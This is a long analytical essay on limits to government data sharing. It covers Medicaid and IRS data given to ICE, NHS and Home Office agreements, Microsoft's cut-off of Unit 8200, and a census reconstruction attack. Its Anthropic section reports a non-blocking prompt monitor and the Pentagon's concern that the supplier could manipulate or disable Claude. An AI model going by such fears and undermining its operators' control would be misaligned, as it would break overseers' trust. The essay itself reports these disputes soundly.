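Chhabria's second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated 29 December, ruled partly in ICE's favour. He called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted their reasoning on basic contact details, because sharing them was "clearly authorized by law".

He relied mainly on a section of immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1360(b), which requires federal agencies to give DHS, on request, any information in their records about "the identity and location of aliens". A second statute entitles the DHS secretary to other information that federal agencies hold on matters within the department's responsibility. Together, the two statutes give DHS general access to federal information on noncitizens' whereabouts, though other laws may limit that access, as in the separate rulings on tax addresses.

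The states argued that DHS's right to request information did not give CMS a right to disclose it. Chhabria answered that Congress had said DHS "shall" have the data, and that this would be meaningless if agencies could refuse.

Chhabria also rejected the states' arguments from laws that protect health data. The privacy rule they cited under the Affordable Care Act covers data from the insurance marketplaces, which ICE had not requested. He found that the law-enforcement exceptions in HIPAA and the Privacy Act covered immigration enforcement. The Social Security Act allows disclosure under the agency's own regulations "and except as otherwise provided by Federal law". The states read this to mean that CMS would need both a regulation and a statute. Chhabria thought this would let CMS defeat a command from Congress by never writing the regulation.

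His reading is persuasive for addresses, which are exactly what the immigration statute describes. It gives ICE no obvious claim to diagnoses or prescriptions, and the government lost on those. The agencies had not made clear whether ICE could request medical records or data about citizens. At a hearing on 9 December, the government's lawyers told Chhabria that the policy covered only noncitizens without permanent residence, but they wrote in a later brief that it did not rule out obtaining information about citizens.

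The December order allowed HHS to share the suing states' Medicaid data with ICE only for people not lawfully residing in the United States. For those people, HHS could share only six fields: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID. If CMS could not separate these fields from protected information, it could not share them at all. DHS also could not use data outside those limits for immigration enforcement, no matter when it had obtained the data.

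### Three transfers outside the limits

On 7 January 2026, two days after the first injunction lapsed, CMS sent ICE a spreadsheet with data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. CMS had first checked ICE's list against Medicaid records and removed the people those records showed as citizens. Two days later ICE asked for the records of refugees living in Minnesota, and on 19 January CMS sent data on 5,948 of them. Medicaid records showed about 50 of these people as US citizens or nationals.

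Meanwhile, the states were asking the government to confirm that it would not share data about refugees, green-card holders and others with permission to stay. State of California et al.'s *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the replies. On 6 February, the government's lawyers wrote that having a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was legally present. Two weeks later, they wrote that ICE was still working out the "edge cases" in a "large and complex data set". They also said ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used, and that they had asked ICE to quarantine the data.

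By 13 March ICE could identify people with final removal orders, and its lawyers argued that it could lawfully use their records. The states filed their motion on 26 March, even though the government had promised shortly before that ICE would delete the data it had received since the December order. In April the government conceded that both January transfers had exceeded what the court allowed. By then, according to Senator Markey's office, ICE had begun converting the first file into a format its enforcement systems could use.

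At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Judge Chhabria warned that if the government could not be "sufficiently careful", it could not use the information. In late May he ordered a pause in the data sharing.

CMS sent the January file to ICE again on 9 June. The government told the court in July that CMS had done this by mistake while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE, declared that staff had deleted the re-sent file after discovering it and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later ICE ran a broader search and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January file. Briseno then acknowledged "technological difficulties" in assuring the court that ICE had found every version.

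The states also learned that ICE had given the January file to Palantir, a data-analysis firm, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Palantir operates ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens they may be able to deport. No published evidence shows that the file went into ELITE. The government's earlier assurances were about ICE's own systems and did not mention a contractor.

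When the states asked how the government knew that its contractors had purged the data, the government replied that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the file was no longer there. It also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that its customers control their own data and that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. That statement is the best public evidence that Palantir's copy is gone, because removing a file from a chat does not delete downloaded copies.

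### The September ruling and the case since

The Justice Department asked Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a wider group, potentially all immigrants without permanent status. The states replied that ICE had little basis for getting more Medicaid data when it could not find the records it already had.

On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the data of immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about giving ICE data on two groups with temporary protection from deportation: people who came to the country as children and have Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), and people from certain countries that are unsafe to return to, who have Temporary Protected Status. "They are here lawfully," he said. But he left the question open and ordered the parties to agree on the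 injunction's scope, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

No such agreement or final judgment appears in news coverage up to early December 2026, so the December 2025 injunction seems to still be in force, though it is unclear whether the May pause has ended. Like the first injunction, this one is provisional. It lapses 14 days after the government issues a new policy that clarifies what additional information DHS needs and explains the legal and policy basis for obtaining it.

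### Why the permitted records were hard to separate

In April 2026, CHLPI (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, reported experts' warnings that limiting the data to the permitted elements would be difficult or impossible. One reason is that no single field in the data matched the court's category of people not lawfully residing in the country.

The Medicaid records came from T-MSIS, a national database that CMS compiles from the states' reports. The government told the states that CMS had sent ICE data about people listed in T-MSIS as noncitizens. That group includes green-card holders, refugees and foreign students as well as people with no right to stay. ICE had based its requests on its own files about people it was trying to deport, but someone with an open deportation case may be in the country lawfully, such as a green-card holder who is fighting removal and may win.

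Either record may also be out of date. A refugee can become a permanent resident and later a citizen, while an old file still shows the earlier status. In the Minnesota transfer, about 50 people appeared as refugees on ICE's list but as citizens or nationals in Medicaid records, so at least one record was probably wrong or out of date in each case.

Final removal orders gave ICE a much clearer test because an immigration judge or another authority had already decided those cases. But ICE proposed to apply the test after receiving the larger file, while the court required CMS to exclude protected people before sending anything. ICE could instead have sent CMS a list of people with final orders and received only the six fields for each match. The results would still have depended on the accuracy of ICE's list, but ICE would not have received millions of other people's records.

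Part of the difficulty was legal, because the judge had not decided whether DACA recipients counted as lawfully residing, and better software could not have settled that question. Another problem was separating records by state, since ICE's access to the same kind of record was open for Texas but restricted for California. The June transfer showed that a copied spreadsheet does not enforce that difference on its own.

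Some protected information cannot be separated from the data ICE can get. If ICE gets the address of a parent who is in the country unlawfully, it also gets the address of the children who live with that parent, even though the children's own Medicaid records are off limits. According to the senators' letter, 5.9 million US citizen children live with at least one noncitizen family member.

The structure of the data does not excuse all three breaches. CMS could identify citizens in its records, since it had removed some before the 7 January transfer. ICE knew that the Minnesota records belonged to refugees when it requested them. The December order had already forbidden CMS to share records that it could not separate.

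### What the order prevented and what it exposed

As far as the published filings show, the August injunction prevented new sharing for almost five months. It came too late to stop the June 2025 transfers, and the states still wanted to know how ICE had handled data received before the December order. But the injunction ended ICE's direct access to the suing states' records under the July agreement and forced the agencies to define what they wanted.

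The December order partly worked. It narrowed what ICE could lawfully obtain, and published accounts of the three breaches do not mention treatment records. The limit on sharing failed for the people whose data CMS wrongly sent. Evidence on whether the separate limit on use held comes largely from ICE's assurances. The quarantine and the later halt may well have kept the January file out of deportation operations, but ICE had started preparing the file for its enforcement systems and later found copies that it should have deleted. In August 2026 the senators asked DHS whether any arrest or investigation had drawn on the three transfers.

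The order did more to expose the breaches than to prevent them. The states could demand documents, and officials had to explain to the judge what had happened. The government admitted the first transfer about three months after making it, whereas historians took 64 years to find the census list that the Secret Service had obtained in 1943. The early disclosure probably limited the harm, because the government stopped using the data while the dispute continued. But it did not stop CMS from sending the same file again in June, or notify the people in the file that ICE had received their records.

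The court's limits have not protected patients in the other 28 states, where CHLPI reported that ICE continued to obtain and use Medicaid data for enforcement. Chhabria noted in August 2025 that the suing states could have asked him to temporarily suspend the whole policy but had sought relief only for their own data. Officials had made the old promise to patients across the country, but it failed in those 28 states.

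## An audit and an appeal: tax addresses under a stricter statute

In 2025 ICE also sought addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Immigration law gave ICE a strong claim to the addresses in Medicaid files, but a separate, much more detailed law governs tax records. Many people without legal status file tax returns, and in 2017 the IRS said publicly that it had no authority to share tax data with ICE.

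### What section 6103 requires

Congress wrote section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after the Watergate scandal exposed White House efforts to harass people on its "enemies list". The section makes tax returns, and almost everything the IRS learns from them, confidential unless a listed exception applies. Each exception has its own conditions, which Edwards (2026) explains in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, an appeal ruling on the ICE requests.

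Prosecutors need a court order to see someone's tax return for a criminal case or to trace a fugitive through tax records. The exception that ICE used, section 6103(i)(2), doesn't require a judge's approval but covers less. It generally excludes information that taxpayers gave the IRS about themselves, but a clause Congress added in 1978 removes names, mailing addresses and taxpayer numbers from that exclusion. An agency investigating a non-tax crime can therefore obtain an address with a written request.

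The letter must come from the head of a federal agency, an inspector general or certain Justice Department officials. It must give:

- the taxpayer's name and address
- the tax periods concerned
- the law under which the agency is investigating
- the specific reasons why the information is or may be relevant.

The IRS may give the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, so a request must also identify them. They can use it only for that investigation, which must be criminal. Unlike the Privacy Act's law-enforcement exception, this one can't cover civil deportation proceedings, so ICE relied on a law that makes it a crime to fail to leave after a final removal order.

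An agency must already have an address for a person before it can get one from the IRS. Edwards explains that investigators can send the address they have to find out whether the person has moved. The requirement also stops an agency from using the IRS to look for people about whom it knows little more than a name.

### The agreement and the request

On 7 April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries signed a data-sharing agreement. Its written terms were slightly stricter than the statute's because they also required ICE to give the date and case number of each person's removal order. The IRS promised to review every request and return any that did not meet the legal requirements.

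The agreement also reversed a long-standing IRS position. The agency's manual said, "Requests for addresses only are invalid", but the IRS could abandon that reading of the statute without a vote in Congress.

Homeland Security said it would use the tax data to enforce "long-neglected criminal laws", according to Fox News. This is a legitimate aim, and people who ignore a removal order may well have moved since ICE last had their address. But the size of the request makes the explanation harder to accept. On 27 June 2025 ICE asked for the addresses in more than 1.2 million records at once. To meet the statute's conditions, it would have needed officers working directly on a criminal investigation of each person on the list.

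### How 99999 passed as a postal code

On 7 August the IRS gave ICE addresses for 47,289 records, covering about 46,965 people. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a June report by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, describes how the agency selected the records. Because it had so many requests to process, the IRS wrote a program to check them. The program's first filter rejected a request if the address field was blank or did not contain a five- or nine-digit number, the two lengths of a US postal code. It did not check whether the number was a real postal code, or even whether it was meant to be one.

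The auditors made up some addresses to show the format of entries that had passed. One is "NO ADDRESS PROVIDED USA, TX, 999990000". A request with that entry would have gone through the program as follows:

1. The address field contains text, so it is not blank.
2. The number 999990000 has nine digits, so the program accepts it as a postal code.
3. ICE has supplied a taxpayer number, so the program finds the tax account, checks that it has been active recently and compares the names. It does not compare the addresses.
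4. The names match, and the IRS sends ICE the person's last known address.

ICE had written that it had no address, and the program accepted this as an address. Another of the auditors' examples, "12345 MAIN STREET HOMETOWN, TX", has no postal code but passed because the street number has five digits.

When ICE did not supply a taxpayer number, the program was far stricter and required an exact match on both name and address. It treated "AVE." and "AVE" as different, so a full stop could make it reject a genuine match. Even with a taxpayer number, a missing space in a first name could also make it reject a genuine match.

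ICE received addresses for less than 4 per cent of the records it asked about, but that does not mean the statute narrowed the request. Some records failed to match because of punctuation or spacing, though TIGTA did not count how many. These obstacles were accidental, like the incompatible software that delayed the Prüm network, and a better matching program could have released many more addresses.

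The auditors also looked at how well ICE protected tax data. ICE had previously received some of this data through the Justice Department, so the IRS had reviewed its security in November 2023. Some of the problems found in that review were still unresolved when the IRS sent the addresses. ICE had missed three consecutive deadlines for reporting its progress on fixing them, and the plan it submitted in July 2025 gave no completion dates. By May 2026 it had not sent the next update, and a government shutdown had postponed the IRS's follow-up visit.

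The public version of the audit leaves out the number and nature of the security problems, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were. ICE had told the IRS that it advised staff not to receive tax data directly, but to view it at federal prosecutors' offices or work jointly with an IRS investigator. The auditors could not verify this. FedScoop's *Judge blocks IRS-ICE data sharing agreement* reports that a later court order referred to an ICE employee whose work computer held the August data.

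### Two appeal rulings

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on the data sharing twice in 2026. Immigrant organisations brought the first case before the IRS had shared any addresses. They argued that the IRS could share an address along with other information but not on its own. They cited the IRS manual and a 1982 congressional report that supported their reading.

On 24 February the court rejected that argument and refused to block the agreement. Edwards wrote that the statute was "crystal clear" that the IRS could disclose addresses in response to a valid request. The 1982 report weakens the government's case, but a Senate committee had taken the opposite view a year earlier, and the wording of the 1978 clause is hard to read any other way. The court also held that the agreement mostly restated the law and had no binding effect of its own, so the organisations could not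 challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Edwards expressly left open whether anything the agencies did after signing the agreement was legal. Less than two weeks before the ruling, the government had admitted that the IRS had answered some requests without valid addresses. Edwards warned in the opinion that "not any random address will suffice".

The second case concerned what the IRS had actually done. A non-profit that gives tax advice to people on low incomes had sued, along with a small-business association and two unions. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 21 November, blocking further sharing unless it strictly complied with section 6103(i)(2). Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities,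 court rules* that the appeals court upheld her injunction on 8 September 2026.

Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the IRS had replaced individual review with a "mass, automated review of millions of records at the press of a button", according to All Rise News. Public Citizen, whose lawyers had argued the February case, lists three legal requirements that the procedure let ICE skip when requesting an address: supplying the taxpayer's address, identifying the investigator responsible and explaining why the information was relevant (*Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE*). At the hearing, the government's lawyer had agreed that the implementation did not comply with section 6103, though he called this an error and not the policy itself (Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*).

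The rulings are compatible because the court decided a different question in each. In February it ruled that the IRS may disclose an address if it receives a valid request. In September it ruled that the IRS's procedure was probably unlawful because it did not ensure that requests were valid. Judge Patricia Millett joined both opinions. Both rulings are provisional because the court was assessing who was likely to win, not giving a final judgment.

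The government complained that the injunction would impede criminal investigations by requiring the IRS to notify the district court before disclosing anything. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the judges replied that the IRS could file these notices under seal. ICE can still obtain a particular suspect's address if it sends a proper request.

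### "Less than 5 percent" and 42,695 violations

The auditors told the IRS about the faulty address check in November and December 2025. IRS staff then reviewed the data by hand, and on 11 February 2026 the agency told the district court that "less than 5 percent" of the 47,289 requests it had matched, or at most about 2,360, had potentially incomplete or insufficient addresses. Later that month Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. That is about 90 per cent of the matched requests.

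The IRS counted requests in which the address ICE supplied looked defective, such as those saying the person had refused to give one. Kollar-Kotelly counted every disclosure for which the IRS had not confirmed that ICE's request contained the taxpayer's address. Most requests had matched on name and taxpayer number alone, according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*. The program never compared the addresses in those requests with the tax accounts, so a request with a complete, plausible address in San Antonio could be in the judge's count but not in the IRS's. The other 4,600 or so records were presumably those without a taxpayer number, for which the program did compare addresses.

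Neither figure shows how often ICE received the wrong person's address. A matching name and taxpayer number probably identified the right person in most cases, and many of the addresses ICE supplied may have been correct. But the judge's count better measures how the safeguard performed, because requiring ICE to supply an address protects nobody if the IRS doesn't check it. Kollar-Kotelly said ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*.

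### The addresses ICE already had

The November injunction stopped the IRS from sending more addresses, but it did not govern what ICE did with those it already had, because ICE was not a party to the Washington case. In February 2026, in a separate Massachusetts case, Judge Talwani barred ICE from using the tax data it had received. Homeland Security and ICE also assured the IRS that they would not view, copy or act on the data while the lawsuits continued.

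By then ICE had held the addresses for about six months, and the audit does not establish whether agents had used any of them. The government has appealed against the Massachusetts order, arguing that the law authorises the sharing and that the challengers lack standing (Shaw, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). At an October hearing, the appeal judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026.

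Section 6103 did not prevent the August 2025 transfer. It relied on the IRS to check each request, and the IRS used a program that did not apply the legal test. A court had declined to intervene in May 2025, but it had seen only the agreement's written terms, which required valid requests.

The statute was much more effective once a court could examine the actual procedure. The November injunction prevented further bulk transfers, and the IRS told the auditors that it had sent ICE nothing more under the agreement. In the Medicaid case, the government regained access to basic contact details by giving the judge better reasons. That would not work for the IRS, because section 6103 sets conditions that a judge can compare with what the agency did. IRS employees also have a personal reason to comply, since wilful disclosure can lead to fines or prison.

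ICE could still obtain many of these addresses lawfully. If it sent a valid request for each person, the February ruling would require the IRS to answer. Much of the protection comes from the work this would take. ICE would have to open a criminal investigation, assign an officer and explain its reasons for each of more than a million people.

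## Agreements and supplier contracts: who can enforce a promise about use

Many promises about data exist only in an agreement between public bodies, or in the terms on which a company supplies storage or software, and are not backed by a statute like section 6103. How well such a promise protects anyone depends on who is a party to it, who can detect a breach, who can sue or withdraw, and whether the parties can amend it themselves.

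### Patients' addresses and the Home Office

NHS Digital used to hold national patient data for the health service in England. In January 2017 it began working under a memorandum of understanding with the health department and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. Public bodies usually don't intend written agreements of this kind to be legally binding. According to Digital Health, the Home Office could ask NHS Digital for details such as a patient's date of birth or last known address, to trace immigration offenders and vulnerable people.

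The agreement limited the sharing to non-clinical information, and some of its uses were clearly benign, since an address might help officials find a missing person who was in danger. But patients had given their addresses to get medical care, and the agreement enabled function creep by allowing NHS Digital to pass them on for immigration enforcement. When NHS Digital did so, there was no breach to detect.

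The public learned of the agreement only through a Freedom of Information request, according to *The Memorandum of Understanding* (Wollaston, 2018). Two charities, the National AIDS Trust and Doctors of the World, had brought their concerns to the House of Commons health committee, which Sarah Wollaston chaired. On 31 January 2018 she asked NHS Digital to withdraw from the agreement immediately. In her letter, summarised in *Stop sharing confidential patient information for immigration enforcement purposes* (UK Parliament, 2018), she complained of inadequate consultation and too little regard for ethics and the possible harm to public health.

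Wollaston had written to NHS Digital, but the immigration minister and a health minister also replied, according to the list of letters in UK Parliament's *Memorandum of understanding on data-sharing inquiry*. The government refused to suspend the agreement. In April the committee published a report questioning whether NHS Digital's leaders were independent enough of government and had stood up for patients, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs express “serious concerns” about ability of NHS Digital*. The committee could not order anyone to stop, but the government gave way in May, and NHS Digital later confirmed that it had stopped sharing data under the agreement.

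This case counts as reversed after the fact because the Home Office had already been getting patients' details for more than a year. Two charities and a parliamentary committee brought about the reversal, rather than anything in the agreement, and they could start only after someone discovered that the agreement existed.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier can also make promises about use, or require them from its customers. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

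The unit had collected the calls with its own equipment, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Microsoft had some information about the ministry's activity. In February the Associated Press had used internal Microsoft data to show that the Israeli military's use of the company's products, including cloud storage and AI translation, had soared after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to the agency's later account in Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). But usage figures do not show what a stored file contains, so translating intercepted calls might look much the same on an invoice as translating training manuals.

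Nine days after The Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services", including storage and AI, to a unit of the defence ministry. Employees and activists had been protesting about the military's use of Microsoft's cloud.

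Microsoft could act without a court because it controlled the service. Supplier terms have this advantage over an agreement between ministries, where the receiving agency may already have its own copy of the data. But the recordings were probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reprints passages from The Guardian reporting that the unit appeared to have moved them out of the country within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

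The cut-off was therefore another reversal after the fact, and only a partial one, since it ended one company's part in the surveillance but did not delete the recordings. Unlike in the NHS case, the data did not change purpose, because Unit 8200 had gathered the calls for surveillance from the start. Its use of a commercial cloud service, however, departed from the accepted terms of that service.

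### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Microsoft enforced a term that its customer had broken. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove two terms before any known breach.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically and had no direct view of how the department used the model. A monitor in the government version of Claude recorded a risk score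 for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also supplied the model through partner companies, which had agreed to the policy, so it would learn of a breach only if the department or a contractor reported it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from certain defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply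 chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic's objection was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so restricting the department to lawful uses might not prevent much. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

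The department argued that military decisions belong to the government and that no company should be able to veto them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that officials call the company to ask for any exception they needed during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and he feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic replied that it had no objection to that use and had told the department so before the designation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department had no interest in it.

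The department's point about democratic control is serious. Voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company, and a supplier might also refuse uses that most people support. But a promise to keep to lawful uses adds nothing to the law, so it protects people well where Congress has set a precise limit, as in section 6103, and poorly where the law gives an agency a general access power. The digital rights group EFF supported Anthropic in court but drew a similar conclusion. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objected to a system in which a few people decide in closed contract negotiations how exposed the public is to surveillance, and called on Congress to legislate.

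### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington exclusive authority to hear challenges under one of the laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company under the older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Once the department or a contractor had installed a model, the company could not change it or switch it off. By then the government no longer relied on its earlier claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that a future version of the model might be corrupted.

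Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas read this law as covering the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its use. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not consider the absence of a remote off switch decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains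 each new version, and the department would need new versions. He also held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its speech.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, as she thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or risk designation.

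The two rulings can both stand because the statutes define the risk differently, and Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. The September ruling matters more for Anthropic's defence business because it leaves one designation in force. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided on that request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. After Lin's ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

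Neither case was about enforcing the two prohibitions. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had told the company in February that he had many suppliers to choose from and that none of the others had raised such concerns. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

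On the five-step scale, the case is rated "prevented" for Claude, because the department sought permission for the two uses and did not get it. The rating is weaker than most because the department denied wanting to carry out mass surveillance, and Anthropic could not have seen a breach. The refusal also restricted only one product, and the department's other suppliers were free to agree to different terms.

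### The NHS Federated Data Platform

In the Anthropic dispute, the supplier wanted limits and the government did not, whereas the contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform puts limits on the supplier. Palantir provides the software, which lets hospitals and other health bodies in England combine records held in separate systems, for example to plan operations and manage waiting lists. The customer is NHS England, which absorbed NHS Digital in 2023.

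British data protection law sets much of the content of a contract like this. A company that handles personal data for a public body may do so only on that body's documented instructions. It must give the body the information it needs to check compliance and allow audits, including inspections. When the work ends, it must delete or return the data. If Palantir used patients' records to build a product for another customer, it would break these rules, and NHS England could use its audit rights to look for evidence.

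A clause that binds a supplier to its customer's instructions gives no protection against the customer. Concern about the platform focuses on Palantir because the company also makes the ELITE app that ICE uses, but if NHS England lawfully decided to give addresses from the platform to the Home Office, Palantir would have to carry out the decision. Palantir must warn its customer if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, but it has no general right to overrule it. The same law also lets a supplier depart from its instructions when another domestic law requires it to, so a general access power could override the contract, and an audit would find nothing wrong in either case.

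Strict supplier clauses are still worth having because they deal with a risk that NHS England could not otherwise control. They would not have stopped the 2017 agreement, because the custodian itself agreed to share the addresses.

### Why the people in the records cannot enforce the promise

| Promise | Parties | Who could detect a breach | Who could sue or withdraw | Who could amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
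| NHS Digital agreement | NHS Digital, health department, Home Office | The parties | The parties could withdraw; an agreement of this kind is seldom enforceable in court | The parties |
| Microsoft's terms | Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry | The ministry; Microsoft only in part | Either party | Microsoft, for its standard terms |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Anthropic and the department's suppliers | The department and its contractors | Anthropic, its partners or the department | The parties, by agreement |
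| Federated Data Platform | NHS England and Palantir | NHS England, through audits | Either party | The parties, within data protection and procurement law |

The patients and telephone callers are not parties to these arrangements, and generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. English law lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says they can, or if the term is meant to benefit them and nothing in the contract shows that the parties wanted to keep the right of enforcement to themselves. Commercial contracts often expressly exclude outsiders, and an outsider cannot enforce a memorandum that does not bind its own parties.

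American courts are reluctant to let members of the public enforce government contracts that happen to benefit them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had agreed with the federal government to limit the prices they charged certain clinics. A county that ran such clinics sued, claiming that manufacturers had overcharged them. The Supreme Court refused to let the county enforce the agreements, partly because Congress had put the health department in charge of the scheme and scattered lawsuits could have undermined its control.

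The rule is practical, because a hospital group could hardly run a shared computer system if each of several million patients could sue over any clause or block an amendment. But it leaves enforcement to organisations that may not want to enforce. A ministry will not sue itself for using data it wants, and a supplier that complains about a large customer risks losing the contract or suffering worse consequences, as Anthropic did.

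People who are not parties to the contract may be able to rely on other laws. In Britain, a patient can complain to the data protection regulator or claim compensation in court if a public body or its supplier has handled their data unlawfully. But the claim depends on a breach of data protection law, and it fails if a statute authorised the transfer. The patient also has to find out how their data was used, and in the NHS and Microsoft cases the public learned what was happening from an information request and a newspaper.

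A contract could give the people whose data it covers an express right to enforce the limits on use. It could also require the custodian to publish every request from a receiving agency, and bar the parties from widening the permitted uses without public notice. These terms would make it harder to change the permitted uses quietly, but the parties could later remove the terms unless a statute required them.

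## Technical tests: what system design can and cannot prevent

Public bodies can end an agreement between themselves whenever they want, but they cannot renegotiate a limit that comes from mathematics or from missing data. Even so, each technical measure stops some people and not others. Random errors in a published table protect the records from outsiders, who see only the table. A locked research room can also keep out a receiving agency that has no authority to enter. Very little stops the custodian, which holds the records, runs the software and has to obey lawful orders.

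### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The US Census Bureau has tested how well it protects census records from outsiders. It published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks, the smallest census areas, which can have just one resident. Before compiling the tables, it swapped the locations of some households to mislead anyone looking for a particular family. It kept the resulting 308.7 million individual records confidential, but assumed that it could safely publish totals calculated from them. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption with 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

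A made-up block of three people shows how the method works. One table gives the residents' sex and age: a man of 32, a woman of 33 and a woman of 72. Other tables show that one of the three residents is Asian and the rest are white, that one of the two women is Asian, and that one of the two residents under 65 is Asian. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the man, the younger woman and the older woman, with 1 meaning Asian and 0 meaning white. The tables then become three equations:

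- *a* + *b* + *c* = 1
- *b* + *c* = 1
- *a* + *b* = 1

The first two equations make *a* equal 0, so *b* must be 1 and *c* must be 0. The younger woman is Asian, although no single table links her race to her age and sex. An attacker can then look for a 33-year-old woman on that block in a marketing database and link her name to her race.

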